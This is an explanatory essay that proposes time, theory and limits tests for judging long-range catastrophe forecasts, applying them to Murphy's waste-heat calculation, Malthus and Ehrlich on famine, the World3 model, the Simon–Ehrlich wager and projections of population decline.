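# Judging claims of far-future catastrophe by time frame, theory and limiting factors

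## The three tests and a worked example

People often predict disaster in the far future by taking a change that is small now and extending it over decades or centuries. They have reasoned this way about population growth, falling birth rates, harmful mutations, global warming and artificial intelligence. This reasoning is sometimes right, because small changes can add up. But long projections leave a lot of room for error, and readers who can't redo the science need a way to tell which warnings are serious.

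Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the pattern on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In disputes over immigration, oil, inequality or nature reserves, one side looks at the next small step and finds it harmless, while the other imagines many such steps adding up to something alarming. Hanson accepted that large bad changes can happen, but he thought people who predict them should meet fairly high standards. Their analysis should concern times that we care about and can roughly foresee, rest on our best theories, and consider what might limit a large change. He did not name these standards, but naming them makes them easier to use.

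The *time test* is to work out when the change becomes large, and whether that date is foreseeable and matters to the people addressed. An argument passes the *theory test* if its conclusion follows from the best-supported account of the process. It fails if the conclusion follows only from extrapolation, which extends a past rate of change on the assumption that its causes stay the same. The *limits test* is to look for limiting factors (a scarce input, a physical bound, a human response) that would slow, stop or reverse the change, and to work out how large the change can get given those factors.

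Hanson argued that the more that can happen before a given date, the less anyone can foresee about it. Data alone may be enough to identify a short-term trend, but a longer forecast relies on theory, usually from several fields. More factors also limit a big change than a small one. Many industries may have fewer firms than they used to, for example, but nobody expects a single firm to take over the whole economy. He also said that anyone who thinks individually sensible choices will add up to a bad result should name the fault responsible, such as short-sightedness or a failure to coordinate.

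An argument can pass any two of the tests and fail the third. The Sun is slowly brightening, and in roughly a billion years it will make the Earth too hot for life. The theory is excellent and no known factor will stop the Sun, so the argument for treating this as a problem today fails only the time test. The 1999 book *Dow 36,000*, which predicted that American share prices were about to soar, failed the theory test. According to *Generalizing from One Trend*, the prediction mistook recent gains for the normal state of affairs, and the market crashed soon afterwards. The predicted date was close, and no limit ruled out the number, which the index passed in 2021. The test of limiting factors rules out a third kind of argument. If a bacterium and its descendants kept dividing every twenty minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in under two days. The biology of cell division is sound and the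 time frame is short, but the bacteria would run out of food first.

The theory and limits tests overlap, since a complete theory of bacteria would include their food. Separating them still helps because people often describe one mechanism correctly and leave out everything around it. The theory test doesn't make trend lines worthless. A reader of *Generalizing from One Trend* pointed out that simple trend projections did better than pundits in research by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting.

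### Compounding, ceilings and feedback

Compounding is change by a constant percentage per period, so the amount added depends on the current size. A quantity N₀ that grows at rate r becomes N₀e^(rt) after t years. *Exponential Growth*, a chapter of a textbook by the physicist Tom Murphy, describes a constant doubling time as the hallmark of such growth. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. At 2.3% a year, a quantity doubles in about 30 years and grows tenfold in about a century.

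Real quantities usually meet a ceiling. The simplest model of this is the logistic curve, in which growth slows in proportion to the room left below a ceiling K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt))

Suppose, for illustration, that world energy use is 20.5 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), that r is 2.3%, and that the ceiling is 100 terawatts. After ten years the logistic curve gives 24.5 terawatts and plain compounding gives 25.8, a gap that one recession could hide. After a century the figures are 72 and 205, and after two centuries they are 96 and 2,050. So we can learn very little about whether a ceiling exists from past data that looks exponential. Murphy made a similar point in *Ruthless Extrapolation*, a post on the blog Do the Math, where he argued that current data cannot show whether energy use will plateau or crash, although a continued exponential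 rise already fits the data badly.

Ceilings often work through negative feedback, a response that opposes a change and grows with it. As a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it or find a substitute.

How to test a statement also depends on whether it is a conditional claim or a forecast. A conditional claim is about what would happen if a stated condition, such as growth, continued, while a forecast also includes the claim that it will continue. Showing that growth will slow therefore refutes the forecast but not the conditional claim, which is wrong only if the consequence doesn't follow from the condition.

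### Murphy's energy calculation

Murphy, who teaches at the University of California San Diego, first published his best-known calculation in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011). American energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. He lowered this to 2.3%, a convenient rate because it gives tenfold growth each century, and started from world energy use of 12 terawatts. In 2022 he repeated the calculation from 18 terawatts in *Limits to economic growth*, a comment in *Nature Physics*.

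The physics is short. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth sheds heat only by radiating it to space. The power radiated rises with the fourth power of temperature (the Stefan–Boltzmann law), so the planet warms until what leaves equals what arrives:

absorbed sunlight + human energy use = (Earth's surface area) × σT⁴

σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and T is the temperature at which the Earth radiates. Murphy adds 33 kelvins for the greenhouse effect to get the surface temperature. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre on a disc of 1.275 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and the Earth reflects 29.3% of it, so it absorbs about 122,600 terawatts. With negligible human heat, the equation gives a surface temperature of 288 kelvins, or 15 °C, which is about right.

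*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives energy use in 2022 as 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 20.5 terawatts. Human heat would have to grow about 6,000-fold to match absorbed sunlight, which takes 382 years at 2.3% a year. (Starting from 19 terawatts gives 385.) The surface would then be at about 63 °C. Bringing it to boiling point would require about 264,000 terawatts, nearly 13,000 times current use, which the same growth rate would produce after 416 years.

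The growth rate deserves more suspicion than the physics. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, found that world energy use grew by 2.07% a year between 1965 and 2020. They also worked out that it would grow by only 0.53% if population stopped growing and other trends held. Redoing the sum from 20.5 terawatts gives these dates:

| Yearly growth | Basis for the rate | Doubling time | Human heat equals absorbed sunlight | Surface reaches 100 °C |
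|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | US energy use since 1650 | 24 years | 304 years | 331 years |
| 2.3% | Murphy's round figure | 30 years | 382 years | 416 years |
| 2.07% | World energy use, 1965–2020 | 34 years | 424 years | 462 years |
| 1% | Balbi and Lingam's example | 70 years | 874 years | 951 years |
| 0.53% | Constant population | 131 years | 1,645 years | 1,790 years |

The date depends mostly on the growth rate. Doubling the starting figure brings the date forward by only one doubling time. Abbot and Malani note that even blocking out all sunlight would delay it only a little; in Murphy's equation, at 2.3% growth, the delay is about 17 years.

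The runaway greenhouse, which Abbot and Malani prefer, is a slightly better marker than boiling. It is the point at which a warming and ever wetter atmosphere can no longer shed heat fast enough to settle at a new temperature. In climate models, it occurs at somewhere between 10% and a little over 21% more sunlight than the Earth now receives. If waste heat acts like extra sunlight, growth of 2.3% reaches that point in about 300 years, so Murphy's crude model, if anything, overestimated the time available by a century.

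Murphy makes one mistake, in a side remark that doesn't affect the main result. He puts waste heat at about 0.1 watts per square metre, a tenth of the planet's present energy imbalance from climate change. But he divided by the area of the Earth's disc, while the imbalance is usually averaged over the whole surface, which is four times larger. Balbi and Lingam average waste heat over the whole surface and get 0.04 watts per square metre, which makes the imbalance closer to 25 times the waste heat than ten times.

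Solar power could partly avoid the problem, because panels use sunlight that has already reached the Earth. Balbi and Lingam calculate that panels add heat mainly by being darker than the ground they cover. But the supply of solar power is also limited. In his 2011 post, Murphy estimated that panels on all the world's land, at 20% efficiency, would yield about 7,000 terawatts. If energy use grew 2.3% a year from today's level, it would reach that limit in roughly 255 years, before waste heat would boil anything.

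### What the tests do to it

The calculation easily passes the theory test as a conditional claim, because it uses conservation of energy and an undisputed radiation law, and two independent teams get dates of the same order. It would fail as a forecast, because no theory supports 2.3% growth for four centuries. An older version of the calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that at the current rate of growth human heat would be comparable with the Sun's in under two hundred years. If "comparable" means equal, he needed growth of about 5% a year. His physics has held up well, but energy use has since grown less than half as fast, which roughly doubles the time his calculation gives.

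Murphy wrote that the progression was "in no way" a prediction, and he listed reasons growth will slow: population will not keep climbing for centuries, fossil fuels were a one-time supply, and energy growth has already been slowing for fifty years.

The calculation does poorly on the time test. Four centuries is beyond what most people plan for, and the table's dates range from about 300 to nearly 1,800 years away, depending on which of several defensible growth rates is used. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, describes a common response to a similar argument about economic growth: "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" Some warming does come sooner. In the climate simulations that Balbi and Lingam use as a check, waste heat warms the continental United States and western Europe by about half a degree by 2100, which is far from boiling the oceans. Whether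 four centuries is too far off to matter is partly an ethical question, and Hanson does not simply favor the short view. He and thirteen others wrote *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which compares a focus on the next few decades to a drunk searching for his keys under the streetlight.

The limits test changes the conclusion from "the oceans will boil" to "this growth must stop", which is a much more secure claim and the one Murphy was making. Nobody would survive at 63 °C to build more power stations, so the growth that heats the planet would end well before the oceans boiled. People would presumably respond to the heat long before that, and Murphy thinks it implausible that the economy will ever grow enough for waste heat to be a real concern.

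Identifying a limiting factor doesn't show how growth will stop. An end to growth is less alarming than boiling oceans, but it can still be harmful. The limiting factor can itself be the harm, as when heat kills the people who were producing it. Murphy adds that any delay in negative feedback tends to produce overshoot, in which a quantity rises past a sustainable level and then falls.

### Growth without more energy

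Murphy's larger target was economic growth, and here economists have a serious reply. Output is the value of goods and services, which is not a physical quantity. Abbot and Malani give the example of a fixed plot of land: builders can put up more storeys on it, and television lets one stage entertain millions. They break the growth of energy use into three parts:

energy growth = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

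From 1965 to 2020, energy use grew by 2.07% a year, which equals population growth of 1.54% plus growth in income per person of 1.73%, minus efficiency gains of 1.20%. If energy use and population both stayed flat and the efficiency trend continued, income per person could still grow by 1.2% a year, about 69% of its past rate.

Murphy answers that efficiency has limits too. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into work, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. He expects less than a tenfold improvement in most uses. Further growth would then have to come from activities that need few physical resources, such as counselling or trading art. If half the economy is physical when physical growth ends, and total output keeps growing tenfold per century, the physical share falls to 5% after one century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and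 materials would then cost people almost nothing relative to their incomes. Murphy finds this absurd because these things are scarce and everyone needs them, so one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must eventually stop falling, and that total growth then stops.

The last step requires more than a floor under the physical share. In the standard production function that Abbot and Malani use (the Cobb–Douglas form), energy keeps a constant share of spending however rich people become. Its price rises with incomes, and output can still grow as long as productivity does. For growth to end, productivity must also hit a ceiling, and Murphy's evidence for that concerns motors and lamps more than the economy as a whole. Abbot and Malani do not claim to have settled the matter. Waste heat either never constrains their model economy or does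 so within a few hundred years, depending on the values they choose, for instance for how much harder each new innovation becomes.

The two sides' forecasts for the next century do not differ very much. If output per unit of energy grows 1.2% a year, it will be 3.3 times as high after a hundred years. That is below Murphy's tenfold ceiling, although he expects the growth rate to start below 1% and then decline. After four hundred years of 1.2% growth, it would be nearly 120 times as high. Better machines could supply only a small part of that increase. The rest would have to come from changes in what people value enough to pay for, and we can tell little from physics or the record since 1965 about how far those changes can go.

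## Mass famine from population growth and scarce resources

Murphy's calculation implies that growth in energy use must end, but not how. The argument about how growth ends when food is the limit dates from 1798, when Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. He assumed that people need food and that sexual attraction will stay about as strong as it is. He then argued that an unchecked population multiplies by a constant ratio, while the food supply grows only by constant amounts.

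Malthus took his population growth rate from the United States, where land was plentiful and the population had doubled in 25 years (about 2.8% a year). He had no comparable figure for food, but supposed that Britain might add the equivalent of its present harvest every 25 years, which he thought was more than anyone could reasonably expect. At these rates, Britain's seven million people would become 112 million after a century, with food for 35 million. For the whole world, the same assumptions gave a 512-fold increase in people over 225 years and a tenfold increase in food.

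These figures show what would happen if nothing checked population growth. Malthus expected hunger, disease and postponed marriages to hold numbers down long before Britain contained 77 million people with nothing to eat. He forecast lasting poverty. When food is plentiful, people marry earlier and the population grows. More workers then compete for jobs, so wages fall and food prices rise until people can't afford to marry and growth stops. Cheap labor encourages farmers to cultivate more land, and the cycle starts again.

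### Malthus before and after 1798

Most of earlier history fits this account fairly well. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, quoted estimates in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that the world had five million people in 8000 BC and 500 million in 1650. The population therefore doubled every 1,450 years on average, though it could have doubled in 25, so something was holding it back nearly all the time. As Malthus would have expected, wages in England rose after the Black Death killed a large part of the population, and fell again as numbers recovered. The economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor compared societies up to 1500 in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) and found that places with better land or an earlier start in farming had denser populations but not noticeably richer people.

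The 225 years in Malthus's projection ended in 2023. He used a round figure of one billion for the world's population, which was about right for his time. It is now a little over eight billion, so it has grown about eightfold, doubling every 75 years instead of every 25. The food supply must have grown by more than that, since people eat better than they did in 1798, so a tenfold increase in food was a decent guess.

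Malthus's main mistake was to think that better-fed people would have more surviving children until they were poor again. From the nineteenth century onwards, as incomes rose and fewer children died, couples in one country after another chose smaller families (demographers call this the demographic transition). More food could then raise living standards instead of only increasing the population.

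### Ehrlich's forecasts

Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, brought Malthus's worry to a mass audience. His book had sold more than two million copies by 1971, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes the first edition's forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In the revised edition of 1971, Ehrlich extended the period of famine to the end of the 1980s. He also forecast that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve to death in each year of the 1970s, with far worse to follow by the end of the century. In both editions he wrote that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

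Ehrlich made more extreme forecasts elsewhere. Retro Report lists one that 65 million Americans would be among the dead. The Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) quotes a 1971 speech in which he said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000.

The book's predictions were more plausible in 1968 than they look now. Harvests had failed in 1965 and 1966, food per person had fallen by 2% in one year, and the United States had sent a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Ehrlich knew about the two developments that later proved him wrong, but he discounted both. He saw no sign of a demographic transition in poor countries, and he thought the new wheat and rice varieties could delay famine by a decade or two at best.

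| Subject | Ehrlich's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Famine deaths | Hundreds of millions in the 1970s and 1980s | About 5 million, in famines that each killed 100,000 or more |
| World death rate | A substantial increase | A fall from about 12 per thousand people in 1970 to about 9 in 1990 |
| Food in poor countries | Production falls catastrophically behind population | Food supplies outgrew population on every continent |
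| Births in poor countries | No sign of a transition to small families | The world average fell from about 5 children per woman to about 2.3 |
| Costa Rica | Twice as many people in 1983 as in 1966, on the 1966 trend | About 60% more people |

The famine figure is the sum of the entries for those decades in the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024). The food comparison comes from Human Progress' *On every continent, food supplies have grown faster than the population* and covers the six decades in which the world's population grew from three billion to eight billion. In United Nations data, the food supply rose from about 2,200 calories per person per day in 1961 to nearly 3,000. Farmers achieved this mainly by raising yields, with the average cereal harvest growing from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare to more than 4.

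Ehrlich's figure of ten million deaths a year includes people whom famine tables leave out. As he noted, starving people usually die of some disease as they weaken. Around 1970, roughly 17 million children under five died each year from all causes. Robert Black and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2013 that poor nutrition contributes to about 45% of such deaths. If the share was similar in 1970, seven or eight million children a year were already dying partly because of their diet, which is not far from Ehrlich's number. He forecast that things would get much worse, but deaths of young children have since fallen to about five million a year, while the world's population has more than doubled.

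His population forecast was much more accurate than his famine forecast. He gave a doubling time of 35 years, and the world's population grew from 3.5 billion to 7 billion in about 43. So most of the growth he feared took place without leading to mass starvation.

The famines that did occur had little to do with the ratio of people to food. About 80% of famine deaths in the 1970s were in Bangladesh and Cambodia. The World Peace Foundation blames Bangladesh's famine on floods, the aftermath of civil war and a cut in American food aid, and Cambodia's on the policies of the Khmer Rouge. The economist Amartya Sen found in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had left farm laborers without work, and they could not afford the food that was available. Our World in Data's *Why do far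 fewer people die in famines today?* also cautions that people often overrate the role of food supply per person in the decline of famine.

The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* gives about 130 million famine deaths between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than 9 million from 1970 to 2022. Deaths have risen again in recent years, so this decline may not last. UN Geneva (2026) reports that famine was confirmed in 2025 in Gaza and parts of Sudan, both of which were at war.

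### How World3 works

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) rests on more careful reasoning than Ehrlich's. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a private group of businessmen, officials and scientists. They used a computer model called World3, which built on earlier work by the engineer Jay Forrester.

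World3 tracks a few large stocks: population by age group, industrial and service capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lived pollution. At each step, the program adds what flows into a stock and subtracts what flows out. Some feedback loops compound growth, since more people have more babies and more factories make more machinery for building factories. Others are negative feedbacks, as when hunger or pollution raises the death rate. Several of these act late, which makes overshoot possible. For example, pollution takes about twenty years to do its damage, and couples are slow to change the number of children they want.

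The resource loop drives the most famous result. World3 treats all non-renewable resources as one pool, equal to 250 years' supply at the 1970 rate of use. As the pool empties, industry has to use more of its capital just to extract what is left. That share, f, is 5% while at least 60% of the pool remains. It rises to 10% when half remains and to 50% when 30% remains. If K is the stock of industrial capital, then

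industrial output = K × (1 − f) / 3

About a fourteenth of the capital wears out each year. With f at 5%, replacing it takes 23% of output. With f at 50%, the same capital produces little more than half as much, and replacement takes 43%. Consumers take a fixed 43% of output in the model, so only 14% is left for farms and services, which both need much more. Investment drops below the level needed to replace worn-out machines, and the capital stock starts to shrink. Farms lose the machinery and fertilizer that industry supplied, and food production falls too.

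In the *standard run*, the relationships that governed growth up to 1970 continue without major change. Industrial output and food per person peak in the first decades of the twenty-first century. Population peaks around 2030 and then falls, because people die from lack of food and medical care. Meadows and her colleagues presented this as the system's general tendency and did not claim that the dates were exact.

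They also had a good answer to anyone who hoped that larger reserves would solve the problem. If a resource would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at rate r, it will last

T = ln(1 + rS) / r

World3 starts with enough resources to last 250 years at a constant rate of use. If use grows 4% a year, they last 60 years, and twice as much would last only 76. When the modelers doubled the resources, growth lasted longer and pollution ended it instead. They then assumed nearly unlimited resources, a three-quarters cut in pollution per unit of output, doubled crop yields and perfect birth control, and growth still stopped before 2100. The model avoided collapse only in runs where people also chose to stop the growth of population and capital.

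### Comparisons with later data

Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared three decades of data with the model in his 2008 paper *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*. The data matched the standard run better than the runs with advanced technology or deliberate stabilization. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with a later version of the model in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology* in 2021. This time the data most closely matched the doubled-resources run and the technology run. Growth stops in both within about a decade of her study, but the doubled-resources run then collapses, while the technology run has a milder decline.

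In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the historical data as closely as possible, then ran it forward. It still overshot and collapsed for lack of resources. Most of the peaks were higher than in the original standard run and came a few years later.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. As Herrington acknowledged, the runs barely differ before about 2020, so a good match up to then cannot show which one the world is following. Past energy use likewise cannot show whether there is a ceiling. The prediction of a collapse also needs separate evidence, because a model can get fifty years of growth right and still be wrong about what happens when resources become expensive.

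The next ten years will be a much better test. World hunger, at least, has been falling, contrary to the standard run. WFP's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) puts it at 7.8% of the population in 2025, about 645 million people, down from 8.6% in 2022. If food and industrial output per person are still rising in the late 2030s, even the recalibrated version will be hard to defend.

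### Prices and technical change

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, made the best-known criticisms. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), he attacked Forrester's earlier model, World2, for using relationships that nobody had estimated from evidence. In the model, technology did not improve, nothing could replace a scarce resource, and no prices made people economize or look for alternatives. He also argued that population in the model responded to rising incomes in the opposite direction from real populations.

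Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had varied income while holding food, crowding and pollution fixed, then compared the result with countries where all of these differ at once. Even if Nordhaus was right about World2, his complaint about births does not apply well to World3, where richer couples want fewer children.

The modellers defended the absence of prices by arguing that a price only conveys scarcity to the people who respond to it. In World3, industry moves capital into extraction as soon as resources run down, so adding an explicit price would introduce a delay and make the model less stable. This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody in the model responds to scarcity, but the only response it allows is to put more capital into extracting the same resources. A high copper price also leads people to use aluminium or glass fibre, and World3 can't represent that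 substitution because it has a single pool of resources.

The more important disagreement is about technology. The 1972 runs assume one-time improvements, which compounding growth always overtakes. For instance, if pollution per unit of output is cut by three quarters but output grows at 4% a year, total pollution returns to its original level in 35 years. A group at the University of Sussex showed in *Models of Doom* (1973) that steady improvements of one or two percent a year could postpone the collapse indefinitely. In later versions, Meadows and her colleagues let technology keep improving, with costs and a delay of about twenty years. When technology improved enough in every sector at once, their model avoided a collapse. The result therefore depends on whether improvement keeps compounding, which can't be determined from the structure of the model.

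The historical record favors the economists so far. Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse found in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963) that the labor and capital needed to produce a unit of minerals in the United States fell between 1870 and 1957, even though miners had used up many of the best deposits. *The Limits to Growth* listed known copper reserves of 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at the rate of use then, or 21 if use kept growing. Mines have since produced more than twice that amount, and the US Geological Survey now puts reserves at about a billion tonnes. Reserves include only what companies have found and can profitably mine, and companies have little reason to look for more than a few decades' worth.

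In *Lethal Model 2* (1992), Nordhaus estimated that scarce resources and environmental damage would reduce economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, but technical progress had been adding several times as much. His estimate also depends on past progress continuing. That is an extrapolation too, though it is better supported than World3's resource curve.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and the scientists John Harte and John Holdren accepted. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him the difference.

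World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, more than in any earlier decade, and the real prices of all five metals fell. Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07 because the basket had lost nearly 58% of its value.

Simon was right about the bet, but he was also lucky. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the booms of the previous decade, and a deep recession followed. The price of tin crashed in 1985 when an international agreement supporting it collapsed. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski examined other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60% of the time.

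Winning most of the decades would not make Ehrlich right about scarcity, because one steep fall can cancel several small rises and leave prices unchanged over the century. Ten years of metal prices mostly reflect recessions, wars and the opening of new mines, so they would be a poor measure of long-run scarcity even if Ehrlich had won the bet. They also provide almost no evidence about famine, his original subject. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on fifteen other trends, including global temperature. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, so the two sides were no longer disagreeing about the same thing.

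### Limits on growth and limits on harm

All of these arguments do well on the time test. Malthus thought his checks were already at work, and the troubles projected using World3 fall within the lifetimes of its first readers. Ehrlich applied a similar test himself. He calculated that at the then-current rate of growth there would be 60 million billion people in about 900 years, or 100 for every square yard of the Earth's surface, but he dismissed this as much too far in the future to matter. He was concerned that "the next nine years will probably tell the story." His predictions were wrong, but he deserves credit for giving dates close enough for everyone to check them.

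The theory test gives a mixed result. The claim that population cannot grow forever on a finite planet was sound, and Ehrlich described how births and deaths produce growth rather than simply extrapolating a trend. But he had no good theory connecting growth to famine within a decade. He also knew about the demographic transition, the best available account of birth rates, but assumed it would not reach poor countries in time. World3's causal assumptions are explicit, which is an advantage over extrapolation, but its resource-cost curve had little evidence behind it.

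All of the forecasts can seem to do well on the limits test because they are about limits. But they covered limits on growth much more thoroughly than limits on the harm. A food shortage does limit growth, but it is also the harm itself, like the heat in Murphy's calculation. Accounting more fully for smaller families, higher yields and substitutes for scarce materials, which act before people starve, would have made the forecasts less alarming.

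These factors mattered at different times. If the world's population had kept growing at the late-1960s rate of about 2.1%, it would have been only about 3% larger in 1980 than it was, and 6% larger in 1990. Smaller families therefore did little to prevent famine in the two decades Ehrlich wrote about, and higher yields did far more. The difference is now much larger, with about 8.3 billion people alive instead of 12 billion. Demographers have begun to study what a falling population would mean.

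The limiting factors were not all negative feedbacks either. High grain prices encourage farmers to grow more, but birth rates fell while people were becoming better fed, better educated and more likely to see their children survive, not because food was running out. That fall was fortunate, but it is no reason to think that a worse shortage would have reduced births more.

### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

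A failed forecast can still have been a useful warning. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) makes this point while rejecting most of what Ehrlich said. Plant breeders worked to raise yields, just as programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates. When such work prevents a disaster, people conclude there was never a problem. According to a short biography on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, Ehrlich defended himself in a similar way. He conceded he had underestimated the new crops, but said famine had been less severe partly because birth rates had fallen, as his book had urged.

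Anyone can defend a failed prediction by saying that the warning led people to avert the harm, so this defense needs evidence. The work that averted the harm must have begun after the warning and because of it. There should also be some way to estimate what would have happened without the work, ideally by comparing places that did more of it with places that did less.

Ehrlich's own book came too late to have prompted the improvements in wheat. Norman Borlaug began breeding wheat in Mexico in 1944, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the resulting seed in 1966, two years before *The Population Bomb* appeared. His point about birth rates is weak because the 3% and 6% figures above show only a small effect, and his book could account for only part of it.

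There is a better case that earlier warnings led to crop research. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* traces Ehrlich's ideas to two bestsellers of 1948, and fear of overpopulation was common among officials and philanthropists afterward. The historian Nick Cullather shows in *The Hungry World* (2010) that this fear, together with fear of communism, helped persuade American foundations and governments to pay for crop research in Asia. Letters, budgets and minutes from that time are the right kind of evidence for linking a warning to the research.

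Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender compared 84 countries in *Two Blades of Grass* (2021) to estimate the effects of improved crop varieties. Breeders improved different crops at different times, and countries vary in which crops suit their land, so some benefited earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their policies. The new varieties raised food-crop yields by an estimated 44% between 1965 and 2010 and reduced both death rates and birth rates. The best evidence on family planning comes from Matlab, a district in Bangladesh, where health workers began bringing contraceptives to women's homes in about half the villages in 1977. Fertility in those villages fell to about 15% below that of the others. These studies make it believable that alarm about population did some good, although nobody can say how much of the crop research would have happened anyway.

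The same alarm also did harm. The Los Angeles Times column quotes the journalist Charles Mann on population programs that sterilized millions of people, often by coercion, in countries including Mexico, Peru, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, notes that Ehrlich wanted the United States to supply helicopters and surgical instruments for a compulsory campaign in India. Ehrlich also recommended ending food aid to India and Egypt, which he considered beyond saving. *Generalizing from One Trend* points out that this would have caused mass starvation in both countries and made the forecast look correct.

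## A shrinking human population

Ehrlich feared that birth rates would stay too high, but some economists now worry that they will stay so low that humanity dwindles. These economists start from *replacement fertility*, the number of children per woman that keeps a population the same size in the long run without migration. The usual figure is 2.1 rather than 2 because women have slightly more boys than girls, and some girls die before they can have children.

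The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. It projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN gives an 80% chance of a peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Demographers expected a new edition in July 2026, but the UN Population Division still lists the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

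Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls because past growth has left the world with many young people who have yet to become parents. The UN expects this momentum to account for 79% of growth up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people.

World population may peak earlier and lower than the UN projects. In *Terra Incognita*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that the UN has missed recent falls in fertility in countries such as Egypt and Mexico. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they put world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19. They calculate that the global replacement rate is currently 2.20, because death rates and sex ratios differ between countries. They expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. That is close to the UN's low-birth scenario, for which Wood Mackenzie's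 *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) gives a population of 8.9 billion in 2053 and 7.0 billion in 2100.

The UN has lowered its population projection for 2100 by a billion since its 2015 edition, which projected 11.2 billion. China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024. But the data are poor in some of the countries that matter most. Engelman (2026), in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*, notes that only about a quarter of countries have held a census since 2020, and that Nigeria last held one in 2006–2007.

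### The arithmetic of decline

The UN projection stops in 2100, just after the peak, so the alarming figures come from extending low fertility much further. If women have F children on average and replacement is R, each generation is F/R times as large as the one before. After g generations, a population that started at N₀ is

N = N₀ × (F/R)^g

With 1.5 children per woman and a replacement rate of 2.1, each generation is about 71% of the last. Ten billion people become 7.1 billion after one generation, 1.9 billion after five and about 346 million after ten. If a generation is 30 years, that takes three centuries. The results for other birth rates are very different:

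| Children per woman | Time for population to halve | 10 billion people after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 426 years | 6.1 billion |
| 1.8 | 135 years | 2.1 billion |
| 1.6 (United States) | 76 years | 660 million |
| 1.5 (European Union) | 62 years | 346 million |
| 0.87 (Thailand in 2025) | 24 years | 1.5 million |

The population decline compounds, and is just as sensitive to the rate as Murphy's energy calculation. A difference of only 0.3 children per woman changes the final population by a factor of six.

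### Spears and Geruso's argument

*After the Spike* (2025), by the University of Texas at Austin economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, makes the fullest case for concern. They find that if the whole world adopted the current American average of 1.6 children, the population could fall from a peak of 10 billion to below 2 billion within three hundred years. About 120 billion people have been born so far. On this path the total would stay below 150 billion, so about four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

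They say humanity has a few decades to prepare, and they do not call this an immediate crisis. They also insist that people should be free to have as few children as they like. But they claim that a stable population would be better than one that keeps shrinking. People make the discoveries that raise living standards, so fewer people would mean less progress. A small population might also not survive a catastrophe that a larger one would. And billions of good lives would never be lived, which matters only if we owe something to people who might never exist.

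The catastrophe argument is weaker than the one about progress. A world population of 346 million would be about two-thirds of Ehrlich's estimate for 1650, when humanity was not close to extinction. The danger would be much greater at 1.5 million, but the world would have to match Thailand's fertility rate for three centuries to fall that far.

Spears and Geruso work out what would happen if present birth rates continued, and they forecast that the population decline won't reverse by itself. They don't expect it to continue until only two people are left, because they think something would eventually change, for better or worse.

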